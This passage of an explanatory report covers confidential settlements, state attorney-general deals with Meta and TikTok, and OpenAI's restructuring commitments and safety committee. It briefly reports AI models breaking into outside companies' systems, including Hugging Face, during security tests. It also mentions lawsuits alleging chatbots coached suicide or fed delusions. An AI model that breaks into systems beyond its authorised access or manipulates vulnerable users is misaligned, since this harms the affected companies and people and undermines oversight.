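The trial made public evidence that a settlement would probably have kept private. Tesla had said it couldn't find important data from the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer and showed that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the collision. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not deliberately hidden anything. Jurors also heard that federal safety investigators had urged carmakers in 2017 to restrict systems like Autopilot to the roads they were designed for, and that Tesla had let Autopilot work on other roads.

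The trial also made Tesla's defense public. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and Tesla argued that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. Trials can also show the public that a company was not to blame, as when juries in two California trials cleared Autopilot in 2023.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the *Benavides* verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said on the day of the verdict that it would appeal, and the case then moved to the appeal stage. The Eleventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Florida, could still reduce the award or throw it out.

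| | *Garcia* | *Benavides* |
|---|---|---|
| From death to outcome | Just under two years, to a settlement in principle | Over six years, to a verdict open to appeal |
| Amount | Secret | About $243 million from Tesla |
| Evidence from inside the company | No jury saw it | Lawyers presented it in open court |
| Required safety changes | None announced | None, because the jury awarded only money |

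The last row is a point in favour of settlement. A jury in an injury case can't order a company to redesign its product, but a settlement can include any safety term the company will accept. However, if the term is secret, nobody else can insist on the same protection.

Companies have continued to settle privately after public trials. About six weeks after the verdict, Tesla settled two more suits over 2019 crashes in California, again on confidential terms. Social media companies have also settled cases since the first Los Angeles jury trial. Meta settled with two plaintiffs before the second trial, as CBS News reported in *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*. Snap then settled with them during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

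### What secrecy gives families and costs everyone else

A family may want secrecy as much as the company does. A trial in the Garcia case would have shown a jury and the press a dead child's sexualised conversations and state of mind. A published payment can also attract fraudsters and relatives asking for money. Companies will often pay extra for confidentiality, but how much extra is unknown because the sums are secret.

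The harm to others from confidentiality depends on what stays hidden. Garcia's complaint was public from the start and quoted the conversations at length. The joint statement with Character.AI said the families would continue their advocacy, so the settlements evidently did not silence them altogether. Parents already had a warning, but they lost the chance to see evidence from inside the companies, such as how many suicidal users Character.AI knew about and what Google had been told.

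Confidential settlements keep other plaintiffs from learning what a similar claim is worth, and courts don't readily help them find out. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that a Texas federal court refused to show OpenAI a confidential settlement between two other parties to an antitrust suit that OpenAI was still defending, because the judge thought the terms were irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI.

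Secrecy has done serious harm in some older product cases. In the 1990s the tyre maker Firestone settled suits over tyres whose treads came apart, often on confidential terms. It recalled millions of them in August 2000, after a Houston television station reported on crashes involving the tyres, and regulators eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths. But confidential settlements were only one reason for the silence. Keith Bradsher reported in *The New York Times* in 2001 that some plaintiffs' lawyers had spotted the pattern by 1996 and chose not to tell regulators. They feared that an inconclusive investigation would hurt their clients' cases, so a ban on secret settlements would not have made them speak.

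General Motors reached a confidential settlement in 2013 with the parents of Brooke Melton, a nurse killed when her car's ignition switch slipped out of position. Their lawyer had found that GM had redesigned the switch without changing its part number. GM began its recall about five months after settling, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The lawsuit exposed the defect and the settlement did not keep it secret for long, although GM had settled earlier claims without fixing the cars.

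*Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court* (2004), a Federal Judicial Center study of nearly 289,000 federal civil cases, found sealed settlements in 0.44 percent of them. In 97 percent of the cases with sealed settlements, the complaint was open to the public, which suggests that outright concealment of a claim is rare. However, most confidential settlements are never filed in court, so the study couldn't count them.

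Sealed evidence may matter more than sealed settlements. In 2019 Reuters examined 115 of the largest groups of defective-product cases in federal courts over two decades and found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of them, usually without explanation. Parties often agree to sealing early in a case so that they can exchange documents faster. A trial would make many of the documents public, but a settlement generally leaves them sealed.

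In "Secrecy and Safety" (2005), the economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum modelled how confidential settlements affect product design. In their model, a company that settles in confidence sells less safe products on average than one committed to openness, because later customers can't learn from earlier injuries. Customers who suspect this buy less, so secrecy can also cost the company money. The result fits hazards known only to past victims better than it fits the Character.AI allegations, which were national news within a day.

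### Laws against hiding a hazard

A few states restrict secrecy when a product is dangerous. Florida, where Garcia sued, has one of the broadest laws. Its Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 forbids judges from concealing a "public hazard", which includes a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. Any part of a contract that hides such a hazard is unenforceable, and affected people, including journalists, can challenge the secrecy.

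Nobody appears to have used the act against the Character.AI settlement, and a challenge would be difficult. Garcia's case was in federal court, where the part of the act that restrains judges may not apply, though the part on contracts is ordinary state law. Character.AI could argue that once it had barred minors from its chats, the chats were no longer likely to injure them. Because the allegations were already public, a challenger would also have to show, without having seen the contract, that it hides something more that would help people protect themselves.

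Texas took a different approach the same year. Its Rule 76a presumes that court records are open, and it extends to some settlements that the parties never file, if they restrict disclosure of information likely to affect public health or safety. The rule exempts the amount paid, which is sensible for injury claims because the sum reveals more about the family's finances than about the product. Washington State also limits agreements that hide hazardous products. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a federal version since the 1990s, but Congress has not passed one.

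Critics say such laws would discourage settlement. In 2002, the federal trial court in South Carolina stopped sealing settlements filed with it, which tested part of that claim. Joseph Anderson, its chief judge at the time, later reported that cases continued to settle much as before. His evidence is encouraging but limited, since the parties could still keep an agreement secret by not filing it. In "Illuminating Secrecy" (2007), Scott Moss warned that a stricter ban might lead companies to settle before anyone sues. There would then be no public complaint, and the terms would stay secret.

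Secret settlements are less harmful in the car industry because carmakers must report death and injury claims to the federal safety regulator. Congress imposed this duty after the Firestone recall, and since 2021 the regulator has also collected reports of crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Tesla can therefore settle with a family without hiding the crash from the government. Chatbot makers have no comparable federal duty. From July 2027, California's chatbot law will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users were hurt.

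### The suits against OpenAI

Cases against OpenAI may resolve the questions left open in *Garcia*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", and OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Another family says the chatbot goaded a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas into ignoring his relatives before he died by suicide.

Many of the private suits are now in one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and lawyers are still adding to it. On 16 October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group that helped bring Garcia's case, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. In the others, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which both are recovering. No verdict or settlement in the proceeding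 is publicly known.

The Social Media Victims Law Center, which settled with Character.AI in January, also represents Habib's family. Legal ethics rules in most states prohibit settlements that restrict whom a lawyer may represent in future, so a company can't pay a law firm to stay out of later cases. The firm may have to keep Character.AI's documents confidential, but it knows what kinds of documents to request from OpenAI.

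OpenAI could still settle with each family in turn, but that is harder to do quietly in a coordinated proceeding, where the judge can schedule bellwether trials, as in the social media litigation.

Another kind of injury occurred in 2026, when AI models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside companies' computer systems during security tests. No public settlement is known to have followed. The affected companies may have suffered too little damage to sue, or may have preferred not to publicize a break-in. They may also have settled before filing anything, leaving no complaint for outsiders to read.

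## Product rules negotiated by state attorneys general

State attorneys general usually publish their settlements, and they can obtain product changes that a jury in an injury case can't order. In October 2023 a group of them sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children hooked, misled the public about the risks and collected data from children under 13 in breach of federal privacy law. Four of the states went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to testify.

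The District of Columbia's attorney general called Meta's settlement the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco cases of the 1990s, in a press release that Congress Heights on the Rise reposted as *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026). The settlement doesn't cover AI chatbots, but it is the most detailed attempt so far to turn an agreement with one company into rules for its competitors. States have now begun suing AI companies too.

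### What Meta agreed to

The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Florida and New Mexico did not settle.

Published totals for the deal range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) totals the figures in the agreement's exhibits. The ten instalments include $11.66 billion that is guaranteed and $5.02 billion that depends on Meta's rivals. Meta also owes $75 million for the states' legal costs and $459 million for older privacy claims, which brings the maximum to $17.2 billion and the guaranteed part to $12.2 billion. Meta's total of about $18 billion probably includes Texas. The guaranteed instalments average $1.17 billion a year,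 or about two days of Meta's advertising revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate.

In return for the release, Meta also has to change its products. By default, a teenager will be able to use its apps for a total of two hours a day, and not at all between midnight and 6am. Only a supervising parent can loosen the daily limit. Messaging is exempt from both limits, and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours. Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers, block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer a feed without personalised recommendations. It generally has six months to make the changes, until late February 2027.

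The limits work only if Meta knows who is a teenager. Within a year it must start checking the age of every user in the participating states, by estimating it or asking for proof. If Meta hasn't assessed a new user's age within 14 days of their joining, it will treat them as a teenager, whatever age they gave. If it uses a commercial age check, the check may mistake no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. Meta's own methods are allowed higher error rates at first, of 7 and 14 percent. Quite a few older teenagers could therefore escape the limits without Meta breaching the agreement.

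### Approval in a day

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment on 26 August, the same day the parties asked her to. The agreement had to be "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy, according to the standard quoted in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). In little more than a page, the parties argued that it met this standard because experienced lawyers had negotiated for more than two years and the promised changes dealt directly with the violations in the complaint.

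The Anthropic class settlement took more than ten months from its first filing to final approval, with notice to class members and hearings in between. Nobody had to notify the teenagers whose use Meta would limit, and same-day approval left outsiders no time to object. However, Gonzalez Rogers knew the litigation well because she had handled it for years and the trial was already under way.

Her judgment covers the 29 states named in the motion, although MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) counted 27. The other participants need their own consent judgments before Meta pays them.

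### How the industry-adoption clause works

Meta argued that teenagers restricted on one app will simply move to another. About 30 percent of the instalments and the strictest time limits therefore depend on three competitors: Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, describe three ways for a rival to adopt the rules:

1. It signs a settlement or other binding commitment with substantially the same duties.
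2. A state or federal law imposes equivalent duties on it.
3. It adopts the rules voluntarily and an independent auditor certifies that it complies.

Each rival must also be subject to age checks at least as strict as Meta's and to at least five years of outside audits. Once all three rivals meet these conditions in a state, Meta must tighten its own limits there.

| Term | Before all three rivals adopt the rules | While all three are bound |
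|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Meta's apps | One hour per app and two hours across Meta's apps |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Length of Meta's commitment | Five years | Up to the full ten-year term |
| Instalments | $11.66 billion in total | Up to $5.02 billion more, if rivals also pay |

Another condition for the extra money is that every rival with annual profits above $10 billion must owe the state at least as much as Meta's extra payments to it. States can also meet this condition as a group. A state that never qualifies loses its share of the $5.02 billion.

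New Jersey is guaranteed $525.6 million from Meta in instalments and could receive $752.2 million. If YouTube and TikTok sign equivalent agreements with the state but Snap refuses, nothing changes for Meta. A 16-year-old in New Jersey can still spend two hours a day on Instagram, and Meta keeps the other $226.6 million. If Snap then signs, the teenager can spend only one hour a day on Instagram, plus another hour on Facebook, and the night block starts at 10pm. New Jersey gets the extra money only if Google, which owns YouTube, also owes it at least $226.6 million. TikTok would have to match that amount too if its profits are high enough. Snap's profits are far below the $10 billion threshold, so it would not have to pay if it signed, but it could still block the stricter rules by refusing.

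In its simpler summary for investors, Meta (2026) named only YouTube and TikTok and tied half of the extra money to a matching payment from each.

If a new competitor isn't bound by equivalent rules, the industry no longer counts as having adopted them, and Meta can return to its looser limits. An app counts as a competitor if, for four months in a row, it competes for teenagers' time with user-made video and images, has at least 5 million teenage users in the United States, and is used by them for an average of at least 30 minutes a day. Messaging apps, games and AI chatbots don't count.

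The agreement also has two most-favoured-nation clauses. If a state gives one of Meta's rivals more favourable terms in settling comparable claims, it must adjust its deal with Meta to match. If Meta agrees to stricter duties with one of the states, those duties extend to all of them within 30 days.

It is unclear whether Meta wants the clause to succeed. Full adoption would cost Meta $5 billion and reduce the time teenagers spend on its platforms, but it would also reduce the time they spend on rival platforms. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) calls the terms a "new industry standard" and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt them. The agreement itself says that it sets no standard of care and is not a precedent in states that did not take part.

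On a panel the day after the settlement (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*), Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, doubted that all three rivals would agree. But she thought the clause could encourage legislators to act, because a law in one state might release the $5 billion for every state. That looks too optimistic because, as PPC Land describes the agreement, the test generally applies to each state separately, and a law on time limits wouldn't satisfy the condition that rivals also pay.

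### TikTok's deal with Alabama

TikTok settled with Alabama about a month after the Meta agreement. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found some wording identical to Meta's but called the product commitments "pretty weak" by comparison. TikTok pays Alabama $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle.

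TikTok's settlement is an early test of Meta's clause. If TikTok's duties are substantively equivalent to Meta's, Snap and YouTube are the only two of the three rivals not yet bound in Alabama. If they are weaker, the settlement doesn't count as adoption, and Meta could use its most-favoured-nation clause to ask Alabama for weaker terms too. An agreement meant to raise standards across the industry could then lower them. Meta isn't publicly known to have made such a request, and Meta and Alabama might disagree about whether the terms are comparable.

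Alabama would gain more money from the spread of TikTok's terms than from the spread of Meta's. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) put its settlement with Meta at $117.1 million. In the states whose figures are public, Meta's extra payments are 43 percent of the guaranteed ones. At that ratio, Alabama would gain between $35 million and $50 million if Meta's terms spread to all three rivals, depending on whether the $117.1 million already includes the extra payments. It would gain $183.8 million if TikTok's terms spread to enough other states.

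### The tobacco settlement of 1998

Keller has found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors, though the tobacco Master Settlement Agreement came close. In November 1998 the four largest US cigarette makers settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to keep paying after that, and to stop using billboards, cartoon characters and other advertising that appealed to young people.

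The companies would have to raise prices to cover the payments, and they worried that manufacturers outside the agreement would undercut them. Smaller companies that joined within 90 days therefore owed nothing on sales up to roughly their existing market share.

The agreement relied on the states to deal with manufacturers that did not join. The companies that had signed could reduce their payments if they lost more than two percentage points of market share and the settlement was a significant cause. But a state could protect its payments by passing and "diligently" enforcing a law that made the other manufacturers put a fixed sum per cigarette into escrow to cover future claims against them. The sum began at about 19 cents a pack and had doubled by 2007, before adjusting for inflation. All the participating states passed such laws. Small manufacturers challenged them on antitrust and constitutional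 grounds, but the courts eventually upheld them. In 2013 arbitrators decided that six states had not enforced their laws diligently in 2003, which put part of those states' payments at risk.

The tobacco agreement thus led legislatures to bind companies that had refused to sign it. States risked a loss under that agreement and can earn a bonus under Meta's, but both give states an incentive to impose requirements on the signatory's competitors. The tobacco laws made those competitors pay money but did not restrict their advertising, whereas Meta's clause requires rivals to change their products.

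Research on the tobacco settlement found real but uneven benefits. The largest manufacturers raised prices by 45 cents a pack when they signed, and the economist David Cutler and colleagues estimated in 2002 that the resulting health gains in Massachusetts would be worth far more than the payments to the state. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) attributed about 22 percent of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002 to "truth", an advertising campaign funded by the settlement. The limits on tobacco advertising had less effect, and Charles King and Michael Siegel (2001) found that magazine advertisements for brands popular with young smokers still reached more than 80 percent of young people in 2000.

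The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that only about 3.5 percent of the tobacco settlement payments states received between 2000 and 2005 went to tobacco control. The Meta agreement suggests uses such as crisis lines and after-school programmes but doesn't require them. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor on Hendrix's panel, was disappointed by the lack of a requirement because tobacco money had ended up paying for things like police gymnasiums.

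Much of the tobacco agreement's effect came from higher prices, which discouraged smoking regardless of how well anyone enforced the other terms. Meta's apps are free, so its settlement payments won't reduce teenagers' use. Any reduction depends on the time limits and age checks.

### Who checks that Meta complies

A committee of up to six attorney general offices will oversee the agreement for the states. The committee and Meta jointly choose an independent auditor. The auditor can interview Meta's staff and examine its systems, raw data and internal documents. It can also take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it. Otherwise the auditor's recommendations don't bind the company, although the states can still ask the court to enforce the consent judgment.

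The states must apparently keep the audit reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that works on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that this would leave parents unable to judge the apps' safety for themselves. The public can read the rules in full but may never learn how well Meta follows them. This is nearly the reverse of the Character.AI settlement, in which the contract was secret but the company's safety changes were public.

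The audits also focus on whether Meta introduces the promised features. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wants independent measurements of the harm young people experience. Cooper agreed that this is what matters, but pointed out that the agreement doesn't prevent the auditor from measuring it. She expected the committee and auditor to settle the work plan in about the first 90 days, so what the audits measure may depend on a plan the public hasn't seen.

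Lawrence doubted that a small committee could supervise a company as large as Meta. He cited the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how government works, which warned in 1994 that regulators overseeing an industry's self-regulation need enough expertise to audit it themselves.

### Objections and the states' answers

Keller's main objection is that settlements appear to offer a way around the First Amendment, which would block many of the laws that states have proposed to protect children online. Teenagers have free speech rights, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Although Meta can choose not to raise its own objections, its users never had the chance to defend their rights.

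Meetali Jain, who runs the litigation group Tech Justice Law, thought the same fact counted in the deal's favour. She told the panel that the attorneys general obtained more than legislatures could have, because companies challenge almost every such law in court. Lawrence thought limits on time were less vulnerable to a challenge than limits on content, and noted that on content Meta had mostly promised to continue what it was already doing. If he is right, the states avoided the hardest constitutional questions partly by accepting weaker terms on content.

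The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the settlement a bad deal for all social media users. It has long argued that age checks threaten adults' privacy and anonymity, since a website can't identify teenagers without checking everyone else. The agreement does require Meta to delete data collected only for age checks once the company no longer needs it. Adults who refuse a check can keep using the apps, but with a teenager's restrictions.

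Jain complained that the agreement relies too much on parents. This is more convincing for the personalised feed than for the time limits. The two-hour limit applies even if parents do nothing, but the feed stays on unless a teenager or parent switches it off, and Cooper said very few people change such settings. She regarded the recommendation algorithms as the "central miss" because they keep people on the apps. Meta has offered a chronological feed in the European Union for two years. The settlement also does not restrict infinite scroll.

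Some critics think the settlement will give Meta an advantage over its competitors. Lawrence called it a "Trojan horse" and warned that its requirements would apply to any start-up. That overstates the clause, which doesn't bind new companies and doesn't count an app until it has 5 million teenage users. But a successful new app would cost every participating state money, giving attorneys general a financial reason to pursue it even if its design were less harmful than Instagram's.

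Lawrence also expected Meta to defend itself in future lawsuits by arguing that it had done everything the states asked. But he thought the agreement would also help other plaintiffs, because Meta would struggle to argue in court that age checks and time limits are impossible once it has introduced them. The release leaves the suits by individuals and school districts in place.

The states generally answer their critics by pointing to how quickly the settlement takes effect and how it might lead to changes across the industry. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) emphasised that the changes would arrive within months, and the Wisconsin Department of Justice called the deal "a down payment" on safer social media across the industry. A verdict would have faced years of appeals, and the Supreme Court has never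 approved the legal theory behind the case. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that the deal was imperfect but contained many of the protections her group had sought. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, noted that nobody gets everything they want from a settlement.

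New Mexico kept litigating instead of settling and, according to Keller, won several cases, including a $25 billion judgment in a data privacy case that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. The other states settled their claims over that scandal for a total of $459 million, an average of under $10 million each. Florida, which is also still suing Meta, accused them of settling for "peanuts". But an appeals court could reduce or overturn a judgment as large as New Mexico's. And in New Mexico's case over harm to young people, the judge declined to order structural changes to Meta's business, partly out of concern for competition, according to Lawrence. The settling states have so far won more product rules than New Mexico, though far less money.

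### From social media to AI

In September 2024 Texas reached one of the first state settlements over an AI product, with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised that its summaries contained "severe hallucinations", meaning seriously false statements, at a rate of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general's office thought the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that for five years it would either explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises or have an independent auditor check them, and would tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

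Massachusetts obtained money as well as product rules in a July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations. The company agreed to pay $2.5 million and test its models for unfair results, to settle claims that its automated lending decisions, including its use of AI models, put Black, Hispanic and immigrant applicants at a disadvantage. Both states relied on existing law, and neither deal depended on what competitors did.

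In December 2025 dozens of attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. They asked the companies to let outside experts test models before release and publish the results without company approval. Eight months later the states accepted less openness from Meta, agreeing to confidential audits. The letter has no legal force, and the states may have to give up some of its demands to get a company to sign an agreement.

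Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued in October. State consumer protection laws generally let an attorney general seek both financial penalties and a court order changing a company's conduct, so a settlement could include product rules like Meta's. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get the five to seven years that social media companies had to work out how to treat young users.

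An industry-adoption clause would be harder to write for chatbots. Meta's agreement depends on only three rivals, each of which runs its own app and can measure how long a teenager uses it. But a teenager can reach the same AI model through dozens of apps, and anyone can run a freely downloadable model without the developer knowing. A clause that required every competitor to adopt the rules might never take effect, while one that covered only the largest companies could push teenagers towards services with fewer safeguards.

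The states also have ways to obtain promises without suing, as California and Delaware did in their non-objection agreements with OpenAI.

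## Safety duties in OpenAI's restructuring agreements

A charity controlled OpenAI, so California and Delaware could bargain with the company without suing it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, would run the business, and the nonprofit would pay for charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

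A charity can't give away valuable assets to suit its investors, and state attorneys general are responsible for preventing it. The statute cited in the memorandum (California Attorney General, 2025) also covers nonprofits that hold assets in California but are incorporated elsewhere. Either Rob Bonta in California or Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, could therefore have asked a court to block the restructuring. Even if OpenAI had won, a suit could have delayed the restructuring past the end of 2025, and SoftBank had reserved the right to cut its investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI missed that deadline.

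The states won their largest concession, continued nonprofit control of OpenAI, before anyone signed an agreement. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a letter that the nonprofit "will remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise". The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for the change of plan. OpenAI's letter also mentions consultation with civic leaders. Negotiating the detailed terms took about five more months.

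EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, argued that the states should instead use their power to have OpenAI transfer the charity's assets to an independent organisation. The model was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit. After moving assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, LAist reported. An independent charity would have had fewer conflicts of interest, but without special voting rights it would have been an outside shareholder with little say over when OpenAI releases a model.

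### What OpenAI promised California

The memorandum of 27 October 2025 has 28 numbered paragraphs. The table lists the ones that matter most for safety and for California's ability to monitor it. "The company" here means OpenAI Group PBC, the new public benefit corporation.

| Paragraph | Promise | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | It is hard to prove what a director considered |
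| 9 | The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | The contract is not public |
| 11 | The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release | Nothing obliges it to use this power |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | The other directors can sit on both boards |
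| 17 | The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | The required contents are vague, and there is no date for the first report |
| 18 | Members of a nonprofit board committee are available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | The meetings can stay private |
| 19 | The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker rights for itself | Notice is not a veto |

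Under paragraph 8, the most unusual, OpenAI's directors may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" when deciding on safety and security. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Suppose a model is ready, but safety staff want another month of testing that would cost $300 million in lost sales. An ordinary board could decide that the tests aren't worth the money, but OpenAI's board must ignore the lost sales. It could still release the model early if it believed that doing so served the mission. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity.

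The committee has become more powerful and more independent since OpenAI created it. According to OpenAI (2024), it began in May 2024 as a group of directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, that made recommendations to the full board. A board resolution that September gave it the oversight powers that the memorandum preserves. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

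Under paragraph 11, the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. This matters because OpenAI writes those thresholds and can change them. But OpenAI can also change the committee's authority. It must notify California before any material change but doesn't need California's consent.

The nonprofit's wider control comes from its Class N shares, which let it appoint the company's directors. The promises about control last only as long as the nonprofit holds those shares, and its board may give them up. That would presumably count as a change of control, so California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would get 21 days' notice. The notice period starts only when he has received all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. If the experts advised against the change, he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

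Delaware's statement contains nearly all the same safety terms under different paragraph numbers. It omits the promises made for California's benefit, such as keeping both headquarters in the state and giving notice of a move. Its main value is that a second official can act. Jennings's successor or Bonta's might have other priorities, but OpenAI can't count on both losing interest. Delaware is also the natural place to bring a claim about directors' duties, because the duties the California memorandum describes come from Delaware law.

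### Who can enforce the promises

The memorandum defines its two parties as the attorney general and the nonprofit. The company that builds and sells the models isn't a party, although many of the promises concern what it will do. If the company failed to publish an annual report, California could sue the nonprofit in San Francisco and ask the judge to make the nonprofit use its control over the company.

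California would need to win that lawsuit before a judge could punish anyone for disobedience, unlike the states that hold Meta's consent judgment. The OpenAI memorandum also has no fines, procedure for correcting a breach, or outside auditor. Ordinary contract damages would help little, because California loses no money when a company ignores a safety committee.

Employees, customers and businesses harmed by an OpenAI model almost certainly can't sue under the memorandum, because paragraph 23 limits its terms to the parties. That paragraph also protects the state. The memorandum contains no release of claims, and Bonta can still sue OpenAI over other matters. OpenAI can't end the arrangement without California's consent.

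The attorneys general also keep their ordinary powers over charities. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had criticised the original plan, argues that they could intervene if the nonprofit failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee released a dangerous model for commercial reasons. This power may be stronger than those in the contract, but it would be hard to use because courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision in good faith, and most safety decisions involve uncertain evidence.

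Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". But they had the most leverage before the restructuring closed, when a lawsuit could have delayed it. OpenAI has since raised $122 billion from investors at a valuation of $852 billion. A judge would be very reluctant to undo the restructuring now, even if OpenAI had broken a promise.

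### What would count as a breach

A breach is easiest to identify when the promise includes a date or a number. Anyone can see whether a second director has joined the nonprofit's board, and Bonta knows whether he received notice of a change.

Paragraph 8 is much harder to apply. Read literally, it is a promise about the company's charter, and the charter contains the required rule. A director who quietly gave weight to revenue would violate the charter and arguably the memorandum. To prove the violation, the state would need emails, minutes or testimony about the director's reasons. The director could reply that an early release served the mission, for instance by giving people better tools to defend against attacks.

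The memorandum gives the committee authority to halt a model's release but doesn't specify when it must do so, so a committee that approved every model would comply. OpenAI would clearly break its promise if it released a model the committee had blocked, or cut the committee's powers without telling California, but a serious safety failure wouldn't be a breach in itself.

The public also can't see the contract that defines the approval right. OpenAI had to give the attorney general a copy but didn't have to publish it. The memorandum says only that the right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and the September 2024 resolution that describes the committee's powers is also secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI needs approval only to release a product, or also to start a training run, test a dangerous model internally or sign a military contract.

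A third private document, the support agreement, covers the staff and technology that the company must provide to the nonprofit for free. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The written terms are generous, but most of that board's members also run the company, so they may never ask for more than the company wants to give.

### The committee's record

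The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said requests for information had also caused delays, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony in a September assessment of OpenAI's compliance and finds it encouraging.

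Kolter was under oath and in a position to know, though he had some interest in showing that his committee worked. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The delays may have come before the restructuring, when the committee already had similar powers, so they show that it can slow a release but not that the agreements caused it to do so.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less encouraging testimony at the same trial. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain argues that this ignores the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. That may be right, but Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so his remark is only weak evidence of how the board sees its job.

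In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of its own security evaluations. This was the most serious test of the agreements so far. The break-in involved unreleased models, so the power to halt a release would not have been enough to prevent it. The committee's oversight also covers model development, and it can require other safety measures. Whether OpenAI needed the committee's approval for the evaluation depends on the secret contract.

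OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. *Not For Private Gain* could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs, or whether the committee had taken part in the decisions that led to the incident. The company may have failed to give its overseers the information they needed, or the committee may have known and approved, in which case the problem was its own judgment. The available evidence doesn't show which happened, and the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public.

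### Compliance after a year

Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments in early September 2026 and found none that OpenAI had definitely broken. It rated them as follows:

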